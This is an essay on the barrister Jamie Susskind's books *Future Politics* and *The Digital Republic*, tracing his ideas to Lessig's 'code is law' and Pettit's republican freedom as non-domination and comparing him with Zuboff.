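# Jamie Susskind's intellectual sources: Lessig's "code is law", Pettit's republicanism, and the comparison with Zuboff

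## Who Jamie Susskind is and what his two books argue

Jamie Susskind (born 1989) is an English barrister who writes about the political power of digital technology. His two main books are *Future Politics: Living Together in a World Transformed by Tech* (2018) and *The Digital Republic: On Freedom and Democracy in the 21st Century* (2022). Both argue that people who own and control powerful technologies hold political power, because everyone else has to live by the rules they write into their products. Both also argue that these people should have to answer for that power. The first claim draws on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had argued since the late 1990s that computer code regulates behaviour much as law does. The second draws on the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who had revived an old "republican" idea of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody holds unchecked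 power over them. Reviewers also compare Susskind with Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is a long attack on the business of collecting personal data.

Susskind read history and politics at Magdalen College, Oxford, and took the top first in his year in 2010, according to his profile at his chambers, 11KBW. A year later he published an academic monograph, *Karl Marx and British Intellectuals in the 1930s*. He has practised at the bar since 2013, mostly in commercial and employment disputes, but also in data protection and online safety. He has held fellowships at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, at Cambridge and at the Berggruen Institute in California. He works outside a university department, and in a 2022 interview, Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, he said that he benefits from not having to publish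 within one academic field. His legal work has also influenced his ideas. When he wants a model for governing software engineers, he tends to use his own profession's regulator, which can fine barristers or strike them off.

### *Future Politics* (2018)

Susskind (2018) begins *Future Politics* with three trends. Digital systems are becoming more capable, and now do things that people once thought needed human creativity. They are becoming more integrated, moving off the desk and into buildings, clothes and bodies. And society is becoming more quantified, as machines record more of what people say, do and feel. He expected the world to hold at least 40 zettabytes of data by 2020, or more than three million books for every living person (quoted in E-International Relations' review *Future Politics*). He calls the combined result of the three trends the "digital lifeworld". In the Carnegie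 Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), an interview from the month of publication, he described it as basically a different stage of human existence.

Susskind argues that "the digital is political". This depends on a broad definition of politics as the ways in which human beings order and bind their collective life. He told the Carnegie Council that someone who looks for politics only in parliaments will miss new forms of power that affect freedom and justice just as deeply. So he devotes a part of the book to each of four old concepts (power, liberty, democracy and justice) and asks what has to change in each concept.

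On power, he sorts the new instruments into force, scrutiny and perception-control: technology limits what people can do, watches them, and filters what they see of the world. He expects states and large technology companies to end up with most of it. On liberty he lays out five possible positions, which Robin Luke Varghese's review *Future Politics* (2026) lists:

- Digital libertarians want freedom from technology.
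- Digital liberals want designers to build for individual freedom.
- Digital confederalists want people to be able to choose the system that suits them best.
- Digital paternalists want technology that protects people from the results of their own choices.
- Digital republicans want nobody to be subject to the arbitrary power of those who control the technology.

Susskind sides with the republicans.

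The part on democracy is more exploratory. Citizens might vote directly through their phones, hand their vote on a local hospital to a consortium of doctors and nurses, or let an AI system vote for them. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that many listeners would find this horrifying but would have to debate it anyway. The part on justice covers algorithms that distribute jobs, loans and insurance, algorithms that rank people and so confer or withhold social standing, and the prospect of mass unemployment alongside concentrated wealth. The last chapter, "Post-Politics", is about how politics might end. Technology might make a few people so much richer, healthier and cleverer than the rest that the two groups stop recognising each other as equals, or superintelligent machines might take control of history from humans.

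Susskind briefly proposes two remedies: transparency, so that outsiders can scrutinise algorithms, and a new separation of powers, so that no single company or state controls all the instruments at once. Varghese finds both thin because Susskind does not explain how anyone could make an algorithm transparent when it is too complex for humans to understand, or which institution could enforce a separation of powers against a company that operates across borders. That seems right to me as a description, if a little hard on a book meant to rework concepts. A more generous reading in E-International Relations is that Susskind was considering what might be done, not issuing a programme.

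### *The Digital Republic* (2022)

Susskind set out his programme four years later. According to the summary that Simon & Schuster carries for the American edition, from Pegasus Books, the trouble comes from a failure to govern technology properly rather than from a few bad people at the top of the industry. Susskind thinks news reports about the industry lead readers to the wrong question because they tend to focus on culprits. When Elon Musk was taking over Twitter, many people asked whether he would run it well. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that the health of public debate should not depend on the wisdom of one private owner, whoever that is.

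When Susskind describes a failure of governance, he means that the existing law is inadequate, not that there is none. The Irish Times' review *The Digital Republic* (2022) reports that in a chapter called "The Mild West" he attacks the notion that technology is a lawless frontier and describes a "baroque entanglement" of weak rules. He thinks some of those rules make matters worse, and he picks out Section 230, the American statute that gives platforms wide immunity over what their users post and over how they moderate it. His main example is consent, and he explained what he calls the consent trap in an April 2023 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology*. He argued that almost nobody reads terms and conditions, that those who do cannot understand them, and that those who can understand them find the wording too vague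 to tell what they are agreeing to. Nobody can negotiate the terms either, yet in many jurisdictions clicking "I agree" is supposed to be a person's first defence against the company that drafted them.

Susskind contrasts digital technology with medicine. A doctor owes a patient a duty of care whatever their contract says, because the doctor has so much more knowledge and power. Parents also owe duties to their children without any contract. Susskind's case for new law mostly extends this reasoning. If digital technology gives its owners power over other people, lawmakers should treat those owners as they treat others in positions of power. He blames the current lack of such laws on "market individualism", his name for an outlook that leaves technology to contracts, competition and self-interest.

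The second book turns the theory of the first into legal proposals. In the 2018 book, digital republicanism was one of five positions on liberty, and E-International Relations locates Susskind's case for it on two pages. The 2022 book takes its title from digital republicanism and tests every proposal against four principles, which cover the survival of the democratic state, the reduction of unaccountable power, the influence of citizens over technology, and restraint on the state itself. Susskind told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that a trusted third party might look inside an algorithm and give it a kitemark (the British stamp for products that meet a standard), but he presented this as one option on a spectrum. By 2022 certification had its own chapter among the proposed institutions. He became less interested in direct democracy, however. He told Bristol Ideas that he was "not wild about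 referendums", and put his hopes in small panels of citizens.

### The remedies of 2022

Susskind offers a menu, on the view that no one set of rules would suit social media, robots and lending algorithms alike.

Susskind proposes that senior people in the tech industry should owe professional duties of integrity and competence, as lawyers and pharmacists do, and face penalties for breaching them. He likes this approach partly because a duty to act with integrity would cover technologies that nobody has invented yet. Certain products would have to be tested and certified or licensed, as under food hygiene or building standards. The regulator would often set only the required result and let the company decide how to achieve it.

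Other proposals would help the public challenge technology companies. Tech tribunals would let individuals contest decisions that affect them. Claimants would struggle to prove what happened inside a secret system, so Susskind would also shift the burden of proof. Once someone makes a credible allegation of, say, discrimination, the company would have to show that its system complies with the law, and it could not argue that the system is too opaque to tell. Tribunals do not help much when the harm is collective. If several platforms together lower the quality of public debate, no single user has a loss that a court could measure. For such cases, Susskind wants enforceable industry-wide standards and an inspectorate with the staff and legal powers to investigate companies and test their systems.

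Susskind would have competition regulators consider media diversity and the concentration of power, not only narrow economic harm, when they judge a merger or a monopoly. He knows that some lawyers will say this is no longer antitrust, and says he does not care what they call it. He would keep governments from intervening over individual social media posts or users. Parliament would set aims, and platforms would have to run adequate and proportionate systems for meeting them. Britain was then considering roughly this approach, which it enacted as the Online Safety Act 2023.

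The citizens' panels, or "deliberative mini-publics", would work rather like juries. Officials would bring together five to 500 citizens for between a weekend and six months, give them information and rules for fair discussion, and ask them for a recommendation. Ireland used such a panel on abortion. Susskind suggests one for a big technology merger, a question that lawyers and officials now settle among themselves. The panels would advise legislatures rather than replace them.

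Su-ming Khoo, a sociologist at the University of Galway, calls these solutions quite familiar in a review titled *The Digital Republic*. They are, and Susskind acknowledges it. He told Bristol Ideas that standards have been around for hundreds of years. His own contribution is the reason for collecting these solutions, which is that each one makes somebody's power answerable. Whether they would work is harder to say. Khoo calls the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a behemoth that authorities can hardly implement. Susskind grants that the GDPR has problems but thinks its common rules have made business between countries easier. He also concedes that companies often outmatch regulators in court and hire away their best scientists. I think this matters because nearly all of these solutions need a capable regulator.

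### The evidence for who influenced him

The best evidence of Lessig's influence is Susskind's own words. Explaining to Democracy Paradox how software enforces rules, he credited "scholars like Larry Lessig" with the claim that code is like law, then used Lessig's illustration of a locked door. The chapter that opens the discussion of power in *Future Politics* is titled "Code is Power", a clear variation on Lessig's "code is law".

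Khoo writes explicitly that Susskind bases digital republicanism on Pettit's theory of non-domination. Susskind's argument supports this, since he shares Pettit's central claim that a subject is unfree under a king who could mistreat him, even if the king never does. But Susskind does not name Pettit in the Carnegie Council, Bristol Ideas or Democracy Paradox interviews. In the latter two, he traced republicanism to ancient Rome and to revolutions and constitutions since. The tradition has many authors, and Susskind draws on others in it. Khoo notes that he invokes Adam Ferguson, the Scottish Enlightenment philosopher, for the "indignant spirit" that gives his first chapter its name.

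Both men also endorsed *Future Politics*. Lessig wrote, in a blurb that the bookseller Powell's reproduces, that there was no better glimpse of the future, "whether correct or not", and added that he thought Susskind was correct. Pettit called the book pathbreaking, on the page for *Future Politics* at the bookseller Abbey's. It is tempting to count these as evidence of influence, and they aren't. A blurb comes after the author has written the book. It shows that the endorser read the result with sympathy, and is silent on what the author had read beforehand. Tony Blair praised *The Digital Republic* just as warmly, and nobody would list him among its philosophical sources on that account. (Lessig's words on the Simon & Schuster page for the second book are the opening of his blurb for the first, so they are not a fresh endorsement either.)

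Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* came out in 2019, so it cannot be a source for Susskind's 2018 book, though it could be one for *The Digital Republic*. Her articles on the theme, which began appearing in the mid-2010s, could have influenced either book. However, she does not come up in any of the three interviews. Two reviewers compare her with Susskind. Varghese says that her diagnosis runs parallel to his, and Khoo recommends her book as the more cogent critique, but neither says that he borrowed from her.

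The remaining sources are smaller. "Lifeworld" is a term from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live it), who used it for the everyday world that people take for granted before they reflect on it. Susskind uses it for a new stage of history, so he seems to have taken the word and only some of the concept. Varghese also reads the chapters on liberty as a reply to Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished negative liberty, or freedom from interference, from positive liberty, or mastery of oneself. Susskind himself mentioned Michel Foucault and Jeremy Bentham to Democracy Paradox as possible sources of the thesis that people who know they are being watched begin to police themselves. But he thought it was too early to say what constant recording would do to behaviour, and that younger people might become less easily ashamed.

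### His statements on AI policy

Susskind gave his fullest account of AI regulation in that same interview of April 2023. When the host asked whether proper regulation meant putting the brakes on some current uses of AI, Susskind said he did not want that, because he was excited about the benefits. He worried instead that legislatures with too little money and expertise would produce slow, politicised laws that industry could capture. A year earlier, though, he had told Bristol Ideas that "just sometimes" a brake might be necessary, before someone unleashed an "earth-destroying technology".

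Much of what he said in 2023 was about machine-learning systems whose individual decisions even their engineers cannot explain. He doubted that demanding reasons for these decisions would achieve much, and described judging a system by its record instead. A regulator could not say why a recruitment program turned down one applicant, but could test whether, over thousands of cases, it rejects applicants of one race more often than others. Such a test would miss another of his examples, Facebook's patented method of rating people's creditworthiness by that of their friends. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race, sex and age, but does not cover whom they associate with.

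His later statements are briefer. In March 2024, just after the European Union passed its AI Act, he recorded a podcast for 11KBW (2024) on the need for leaders to deal with AI's social effects. That June he gave a keynote at a UNESCO conference in Dubrovnik. According to the chambers' summary (2024), he argued that AI "speech" systems and the challenge they pose to human free speech would soon dominate platform governance. He was also the guest on HSF Kramer's *Public Law Podcast Episode 16*, about what to expect on AI from Britain's Labour government. The law firm's page for the episode quotes an unnamed speaker's view that AI is not "ungovernable", though the old concepts for controlling executive power may no longer be adequate. Since then his name has appeared mainly in casework. He acted for the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, in its 2025 case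 against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and advised the communications regulator Ofcom on its investigation of an online suicide forum. Neither job is evidence of his own opinions, because a barrister argues his client's case. The 2023 interview remains the best guide to his views.

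## Lessig's "code is law" and Susskind's "code is power"

Lessig came to the internet from constitutional law. In the early 1990s he belonged to a centre at the University of Chicago that studied the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe. Many people there expected freedom to follow once the state withdrew, but Lessig (2006) recalls in *Code version 2.0* that power moved from the state to mafiosi. When he taught the law of cyberspace at Yale in the spring of 1995, his students held a stronger form of the same hope. They thought that governments could not regulate the internet because it was free by nature. Lessig thought that its freedom depended on its design, not on any inherent nature. He made this case in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which he revised as version 2.0 in 2006.

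### The four regulators

Lessig draws a person as a dot with four forces pressing on it, and uses smoking to explain them:

- Law threatens punishment. American law at the time barred shops from selling cigarettes to anyone under eighteen.
- Social norms work through stigma. Smokers ask before lighting up in someone else's car, though not at a picnic.
- Markets set a price, and dearer cigarettes are harder to buy.
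- Architecture, Lessig's word for the way things are built, imposes physical burdens. Nicotine makes cigarettes hard to give up, and a strong smell limits where people can smoke them.

Lessig argues that code, the instructions built into software and hardware, constrains people in cyberspace as architecture does in physical space. Code determines, for example, whether a website requires a password and whether it records what visitors do. Whoever writes the code makes these choices, and visitors encounter them as conditions of entry. Lessig therefore says that "code is law", an idea he credits to two earlier scholars, William Mitchell and Joel Reidenberg. He knew that lawyers disliked the phrase, because a law against pollution, for example, expresses a society's decision about its values, while a piece of software may not. Lessig did not deny this, but thought that people would learn something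 by ignoring the differences "for a bit".

Because people write code, they can also change it. The internet of 1995 gave its users considerable anonymity, and Lessig saw that both companies and governments had reasons to take it away. A government could even restrict users indirectly, by regulating manufacturers. His plainest example is the broadcast flag, an American scheme to make every device that handles digital television obey a marker in the signal that forbids copying. The law would bind the manufacturer, and viewers would find that copying did not work.

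Law can also work through norms and markets. A government that wants drivers to wear seatbelts can fine those who don't, pay for campaigns that shame them, subsidise insurance for those who do, or require cars that will not start until the belt is on. Lessig thinks officials should compare these methods by what they cost and the values they express. He also sees a political danger in indirect methods, because they hide who made the decision. In 1988, for example, the Reagan administration stopped doctors in federally funded clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning. Patients would have mistaken this government policy for their doctor's medical advice.

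Lessig therefore warns that "left to itself, cyberspace will become a perfect tool of control," and he has companies in mind as much as governments. Somebody will build values into the code in any case, so he wants the public to choose them, much as the American founders chose the checks in their constitution. But he is pessimistic. He would not trust the courts with such choices, and he calls the American government of his day a failure.

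The phrase has since acquired a nearly opposite meaning. Some enthusiasts for blockchains (records that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can alter them) use "code is law" to mean that whatever a program does should stand, even if a court disagrees. A Harvard University Press blog post, reproduced in internetsussex's *The Rule of Code vs. The Rule of Law* (2018), describes blockchain systems whose rules "create order without law" and make the law easier to get around. Lessig observed that code can do some of what law does, and concluded that the public should watch whoever writes it. These enthusiasts start from the same observation but conclude that public institutions should not interfere.

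### The libertarian reply

Cato Unbound (2009), an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, held a debate on what Lessig had got right and wrong. The journalist Declan McCullagh, whom Lessig had criticised by name in the book's last chapter, accepted that architecture matters. He noted that a speed bump makes drivers slow down even if they would ignore a sign, though it may also cause deaths by delaying an ambulance. He disagreed with Lessig about who should choose the architecture. Congress had passed laws that decade such as the CAN-SPAM Act, which in his view legalised junk email, and he saw no reason to expect wiser laws about code.

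Adam Thierer, another libertarian, disputed Lessig's predictions. AOL, the closed online service that had worried Lessig, had opened up to keep its customers. Copy protection had failed, and most people online were still anonymous. Thierer argued that people can escape bad code far more easily than bad law.

Lessig conceded some details, including that digital certificates, which he had expected to identify people online, never became common. But companies had built cheap tools for locating users, inspecting their traffic and tracking them from site to site, and governments had begun to benefit. A French court cited commercial location technology when it ordered Yahoo to filter auctions by users' location. Skilled users might evade such controls, but Lessig compared most users to cows that stay behind a wire fence though they are strong enough to push through it. He replied to McCullagh that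 an exploding appendix is no less dangerous when no surgeon is available.

Lessig's argument is stronger than Thierer's. A customer who leaves AOL for Facebook exchanges one company's coded rules for another's, so AOL's decline shows only that no single set of rules has to last. McCullagh's objection is harder to answer. He can accept that code regulates people and still doubt that politicians would regulate it any better. This is a bigger problem for Susskind than for Lessig, because Susskind's remedies depend on new regulators, while Lessig had said that liberty would not come from another "alphabet soup" of agencies.

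### What Susskind takes from Lessig

Susskind's debt to Lessig is clearest in his example of the door, which he credited to Lessig when speaking to Democracy Paradox. A sign that reads "do not enter" leaves people able to go in and take the consequences, whereas a locked door keeps them out. Most law is like the sign, and code is like the lock. Libraries used to fine borrowers who returned books late, but an e-book disappears from the borrower's device when the loan ends. When Twitter blocked a New York Post article about Hunter Biden shortly before the 2020 American election, it prevented users from tweeting the link rather than punishing them for posting it.

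Susskind also lists ways in which code differs from law. Lessig set the differences aside for the sake of argument, but Susskind's case against technology companies rests on them. Legislators make laws in public and publish the result, while engineers mostly write code in private, and outsiders would struggle to understand it even if they saw it. Laws in a democracy draw some of their authority from elected officials and recognised procedures, but companies write code for profit.

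Code can also set a different rule for each person. The law sets one speed limit based on an assumption about the average driver, but a car could let a driver with a clean record go faster than a careless one. Susskind declined to say whether this flexibility was good or bad, but pointed out that whoever writes the code can adjust the rules to raise profits, as when a vending machine charges more for a Diet Coke on a hot day.

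### The car on the way to hospital

Susskind's most telling example is a self-driving car whose passenger needs to reach a hospital in an emergency. The car will not exceed the speed limit, even by a mile or two an hour. It may also be programmed not to cross land its navigation system marks as private, or not to park in certain places.

In an ordinary car, the driver knows the limit, judges that the emergency matters more, and speeds. A police officer who sees this may let the car go. If a camera catches it, a prosecutor can drop the case, and if the case reaches court, the driver can explain. The court may still fine the driver, but by then the patient is in hospital, and several people have had the chance to consider whether the rule made sense that night.

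Nobody gets that chance in the self-driving car. The company made the decision long before, knowing nothing about this passenger, and no court will review it afterwards because nobody has broken the speed limit. The limit is public law, but the company chose to enforce it without exception. Susskind's complaint about private rule-making therefore applies to the strict enforcement and hardly at all to the limit itself.

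Engineers could write in an exception for emergencies. The software would then have to decide what counts as one, and if it took the passenger's word, people who were late for work would claim an emergency. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to translate into code because they are deliberately vague, to leave room for context. It counts rules for operating machines among those that suit code. The car involves both kinds of rule, because a computer can easily apply a numerical speed limit, but deciding whether someone has a good excuse for exceeding it takes judgement.

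Cars that never sped would probably prevent more deaths than they caused, since most people who speed are not on the way to hospital. The Catholic Herald's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind, OUP, 544pp, £20* raises the moral objection that people cannot choose to do good if they can never do anything bad. This seems overstated, since someone whose car will not speed can still behave badly in many other ways. A car that allowed a few miles an hour over the limit, and kept a record for a court to examine, would address much of Susskind's worry with little loss of safety.

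### Force, scrutiny and perception-control

So far Susskind has mostly restated Lessig with newer examples. He broadens Lessig's thesis when he moves from "code is law" to "code is power" and divides that power into three forms.

The car is an example of force. Susskind illustrates scrutiny with a shared family car. Thirty years ago someone could drive it to meet a lover without their partner finding out. Today the car or a phone records the journey, and the risk of discovery may keep that person at home, although nobody has forbidden the trip. A review of *Future Politics* in Boston Review gives a milder example, a smart fridge that makes its owner too ashamed to snack late at night. Search engines and news feeds exercise perception-control, because they select what people see. Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that the "slice of reality" people get will determine their political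 priorities.

He also asks who holds these powers, in a chapter excerpted in Truthout's *For Tech Firms, Power Lies in the Coding*. Owning a device is not enough to hold them, because the maker usually keeps control of the code inside it and can change that code after the sale. States have some power too, but often get it through companies. Governments asked Google for information more than 10,000 times in 2011, and it complied in 93 per cent of cases. Governments also buy records from data brokers and require internet providers to make their networks easy to wiretap. If these methods fail, they can hack, as America's National Security Agency did with Google's and Yahoo's cloud storage.

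Susskind's "force" is Lessig's "architecture" under another name. Scrutiny fits less neatly into Lessig's scheme. When fear of shame keeps the unfaithful partner at home, a social norm does the regulating and the tracker supplies the evidence. The same record could help a court to convict or an insurer to raise a premium. Scrutiny therefore seems to strengthen norms, law and markets rather than act as a fifth regulator. Lessig saw this too, and expected the internet to become easier to regulate as it became easier to find out who had done what.

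Perception-control has the weakest match in Lessig's scheme. His regulators make an action more or less burdensome, or rule it out. A news feed can leave those burdens unchanged and still change what people know about or want. Lessig mentions a hotel that ended complaints about slow lifts by putting mirrors beside the doors. He classes the mirrors as architecture, but they changed how the wait felt without making the lifts faster or stopping anyone from doing anything. In his example of the federally funded clinics, patients were misled about whose opinion they were hearing. Lessig had no category for such cases, and providing one is Susskind's clearest addition.

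Susskind's three forms also leave out part of Lessig's model, because they describe what technology does to people but not what law, markets and norms do to technology. Boston Review's critic comes close to identifying this gap when arguing that much of the harm comes from business models. YouTube's autoplay leads viewers to extremist videos because the company sells their attention to advertisers, and an algorithm for choosing videos need not work that way. In Lessig's terms, the market is shaping the code. A government that accepted this might tax the advertising and leave the software alone. Sorting technologies into force, scrutiny and perception-control would not lead anyone to that option.

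In an interview with Borek, in *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics*, Susskind said that the market could not regulate these systems well enough, often because large networks turn into monopolies. But his classification has no category for this economic problem.

In *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, the legal scholar Cohen (2021) calls Lessig's model a "simple, flat taxonomy" and says that Reidenberg, unlike Lessig, brought out the complex interplay between regulatory forces. That criticism is hard to reconcile with Lessig's pages on seatbelts, at least in the 2006 version, though Cohen cites the first edition. Her better objection is that digital technology also changes legal institutions from the inside. Companies have taken over many small consumer disputes, and agencies increasingly use automated tools to decide who gets benefits. If she is right,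 the comparison between the car and the court is weaker than it looks, because the court may come to depend on software too.

### Whether control by code is new

Susskind told Democracy Paradox that this source of power does not appear in 20th-century political science textbooks. Lessig's examples suggest that it is older. In one of them, Napoleon III rebuilt Paris from 1853 with wide boulevards, which revolutionaries could not barricade as they had the old winding streets.

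Ződi and Bódig (2025) raise a similar doubt in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, published in the Cambridge Law Journal. They respond to legal theorists such as William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". Lucy thinks modern law treats people as identical and judges them all by general standards, while control by code does not. Ződi and Bódig agree that code differs from traditional law, but think others have exaggerated how new it is.

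On their account, a rule guides people only if they can break it. If satellite navigation keeps a golf cart on the path, the golfer has no rule to follow. The theorist Roger Brownsword infers that such controls are not norms. Ződi and Bódig reply that the norms now apply instead to the people who design, own and run the cart. They add that states have long used safety standards for buildings and vehicles to control behaviour in advance, as well as punishing it afterwards.

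This weakens Susskind's claim to have found a new kind of power, but it supports his choice of target. If the passenger in the self-driving car has no rule to obey, the responsibility lies with the people who built and operate the car. The scale has also changed, since a company can send new instructions to every car it has sold, whereas Napoleon III needed years to rebuild one city.

### Machines that learn their rules

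Susskind told Borek that people cannot get a technology to do what nobody has coded it to do. His examples were a tweet that is too long to send and a North American DVD that will not play on a European machine. Somebody deliberately wrote both of those rules. A machine-learning system, however, learns its behaviour from examples during training, and its engineers may never have written the rule it follows.

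Susskind's own cases show the difference. He described language models that completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse", and a Google search box that suggested antisemitic questions. The systems had picked up patterns in what people wrote and searched for, and no engineer had asked for either result. He added that humans justify decisions by giving reasons, but a trained system may have none that anyone could put into words.

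The door image combines a rule with its enforcement, but the two can be separate in these systems. Suppose a bank's trained model gives a loan applicant a low score and the website then rejects the application. Ordinary code enforces the rejection as firmly as any lock, but nobody wrote the standard that the applicant failed to meet, and perhaps nobody could state it. With chatbots, even the enforcement is unreliable, since a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another.

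*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) applies Lessig's idea to medical AI and finds a similar limit. Developers regulate doctors in Lessig's sense when they choose the training data, the mathematical target for training and the screen layout, because these choices steer doctors' attention. But the paper warns against applying his argument unchanged to systems whose outputs are probabilistic and change over time. Lessig wrote that code "is never found; it is only ever made", though a trained model is partly found, because its developers set up the training and then have to test the result to learn what they have made.

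Susskind's claim that those who write code write the rules therefore needs some adjusting. Companies still decide what to build, release and withdraw, so they hold power, but they may know less about their own rules than a parliament knows about its statutes. His proposal that a company should have to prove its system lawful applies better here than his example of the locked door, because it works even when nobody wrote the rule.

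Lessig's recent worries about AI are different. According to the introduction to an interview with him, Battelle Media's *Why Can't We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?* (2024), he is particularly concerned that an AI-driven information environment has polluted public debate and threatens democratic elections. Susskind's idea of perception-control covers this fear about what people see and believe better than Lessig's own four regulators do.

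## Pettit's idea of freedom and Susskind's digital republic

Lessig's thesis explains how people who write code control others, but a company might use that control only in ways its users like. Susskind thinks these users are still unfree, relying on Pettit's definition of freedom as non-domination. Susskind may also have influenced Pettit, whose *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) lists him among the many allies from whom Pettit has learned.

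### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit starts from interference. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, penalising it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a draft for a New York University seminar, Pettit treats manipulating someone's perception of an option as a way of misrepresenting it. So both what Susskind calls force and much of what he calls perception-control are interference in Pettit's sense.

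Domination is the power to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose an employer could sack staff for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. They can speak only because the employer allows it, so Pettit says they have latitude but not liberty. Berlin compared freedom to having every door open, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one.

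Pettit's best-known case is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give her husband Torvald great power over her but, according to Prospect's summary of the case in an interview with Pettit, Torvald denies her nothing and does not interfere with her choices. Pettit says Nora is not free, because she can do as she likes only as long as Torvald is willing. She would be free if freedom meant the absence of interference.

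The idea goes back to the Roman republic, where writers held that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave, because he lived under another's will. Pettit learned much of this history from Quentin Skinner, whose studies of Machiavelli and other republican authors influenced him from the start. Skinner stresses that people outside the republican tradition also held the idea.

Interference can also occur without domination. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that every coercive law takes away some liberty. Pettit replies that a law does not dominate people who share equally in controlling it. They exercise that control by electing legislators, placing constitutional limits on officials, and challenging decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. Some people will still dislike any given law. Pettit's "tough-luck test" is met if they have reason to put the result down to bad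 luck rather than to a government hostile or indifferent to them.

In the 1990s Pettit called dominating power "arbitrary", but he later preferred "uncontrolled", as Hoeksema (2025) notes in a Dutch doctoral thesis, *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*. "Arbitrary" can suggest a bad or unreasonable decision, and on that reading we would have to judge whether interference was justified before we could say whether a person was free. Pettit meant only that nobody checks the power, so even a ruler who always decides fairly can have arbitrary power in this sense.

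### Susskind's argument

Susskind's case for regulation comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls a major digital technology has power over other people.
2. That power is largely unchecked.
3. People under unchecked power are unfree, even if its holder treats them kindly.
4. Therefore the law should check it.

The claim about kindness comes from Pettit. The claim that the power is largely unchecked is factual, and new laws can make it less true. In *Digital Domination*, a republican study of AI, Hamilton (2025) credits the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act with reducing technology companies' domination. The conclusion also needs a reason for preferring law to other remedies. Pettit argues that only law can plausibly protect citizens in general, since they cannot count on the powerful to stay kind.

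Pettit would restrict Susskind's argument, because he objects most firmly to power over "basic liberties", such as speech, association and changing jobs, which people need to live properly in their society. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Pettit accepts that the list of basic liberties changes with technology. By the standard of basic liberties, Susskind's argument works well for a network where much political debate happens, or for software that screens job applicants, but less well for the rules of a video game.

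### Replacing a bad owner with a good one

Susskind told Democracy Paradox that the problem is "the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk", not either man. Hoeksema's account of Twitter illustrates this. After buying the company in October 2022, Musk dismissed about half the staff, let banned users return, briefly suspended several journalists and blocked links to a rival network.

Suppose Musk had then sold Twitter to someone patient and fair. Users would have had fewer sudden bans and perhaps less abuse to read. But the new owner could still have done everything Musk did, and users would have had no more say than before. Pettit distinguishes between worrying that a powerful person is likely to interfere and worrying that they are able to. A better owner would address only the first worry.

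In December 2022 Musk asked Twitter's users whether he should step down as head of the company and promised to abide by the result. More than 17 million votes came in, 57.5 per cent of them for his departure, and a new chief executive took over the following year. Yet Musk had chosen to hold the poll and to honour it, and he still owned the company. Susskind makes a similar point about Facebook's Oversight Board, a partly independent body that has overturned some of the company's decisions but exists because Facebook's leaders wanted it to.

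Susskind goes too far when he says there is little or no point in hoping for a wiser owner. Pettit grants that freedom from interference still matters when two regimes do equally well or badly on republican grounds. Two platforms with equally unchecked owners fit this case, so users have good reason to prefer the one with the kinder owner.

Susskind needs Pettit's account of what is wrong here, because the philosopher Niko Kolodny's rival account would not support him. Kolodny thinks the real evil is subordination, or ranking below another person. Pettit argues that on this view Torvald could solve Nora's problem by being entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretting his power. Kolodny also denies that an individual can rank below a collective body such as a company. He might still object to the power Musk holds as an individual, but he would have little reason to object to a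 well-meaning board of directors.

### Why clicking "I agree" does not help

Shorter and plainer terms would ease one part of Susskind's "consent trap", users' inability to tell what they are accepting, but his republican objection would remain. Even if every user read and understood a one-page agreement letting the company change its rules or close any account when it likes, those who agreed would be accepting the company's power without gaining any check on it.

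Pettit also thinks a contract can create domination. He wants the state to support people in need partly so that others cannot use that need to pressure them into such contracts.

Some controls let users keep changing their minds after they first consent. Apple lets people tell an app not to track them, and many social networks let them mark posts as unwanted. Hamilton counts these controls as "antipower", Pettit's earlier term for the ability to exercise power in return. They improve on a single click of consent at the start, although the company can usually remove them.

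### Where the four principles come from

Susskind's four principles, as his interviewer at Bristol Ideas summarised them, are these:

- Preservation: the democratic state should survive.
- Domination: the law should reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology.
- Democracy: powerful technologies should, as far as possible, reflect the moral and civic values of the people who live under them.
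- Parsimony: the state should not become too powerful either.

The domination principle is Pettit's, with "unaccountable" in place of "uncontrolled".

The preservation principle is Susskind's own. Hamilton objects that Susskind makes the survival of the democratic state his most basic goal, whereas Pettit values democracy because it protects people from domination. The two aims are usually compatible, since Pettit's idea of freedom requires a state to make protective laws. They could conflict if a government demanded emergency powers over social media to defend itself. The government could cite the preservation principle to justify those powers, while Pettit would ask whether citizens controlled them.

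The democracy principle comes only partly from Pettit, who wants citizens to share control of the law. Susskind also wants technology to follow local values. Holocaust denial is a crime in France but not in the United States, and Susskind sees no reason why French users should live under American rules about speech. Hamilton replies that a community's moral standards can violate some members' freedom. For example, a majority might want platforms to hide a minority's posts. Pettit guards against this by entrenching basic liberties, and Susskind's principle needs the same protection.

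Hamilton also thinks that national laws don't constrain multinational companies enough, and wants supranational institutions like the EU. Susskind expects a patchwork of national rules, in which big markets set standards for the rest, as California did with car emissions. He counts the EU among those markets, so he and Hamilton disagree less than it seems.

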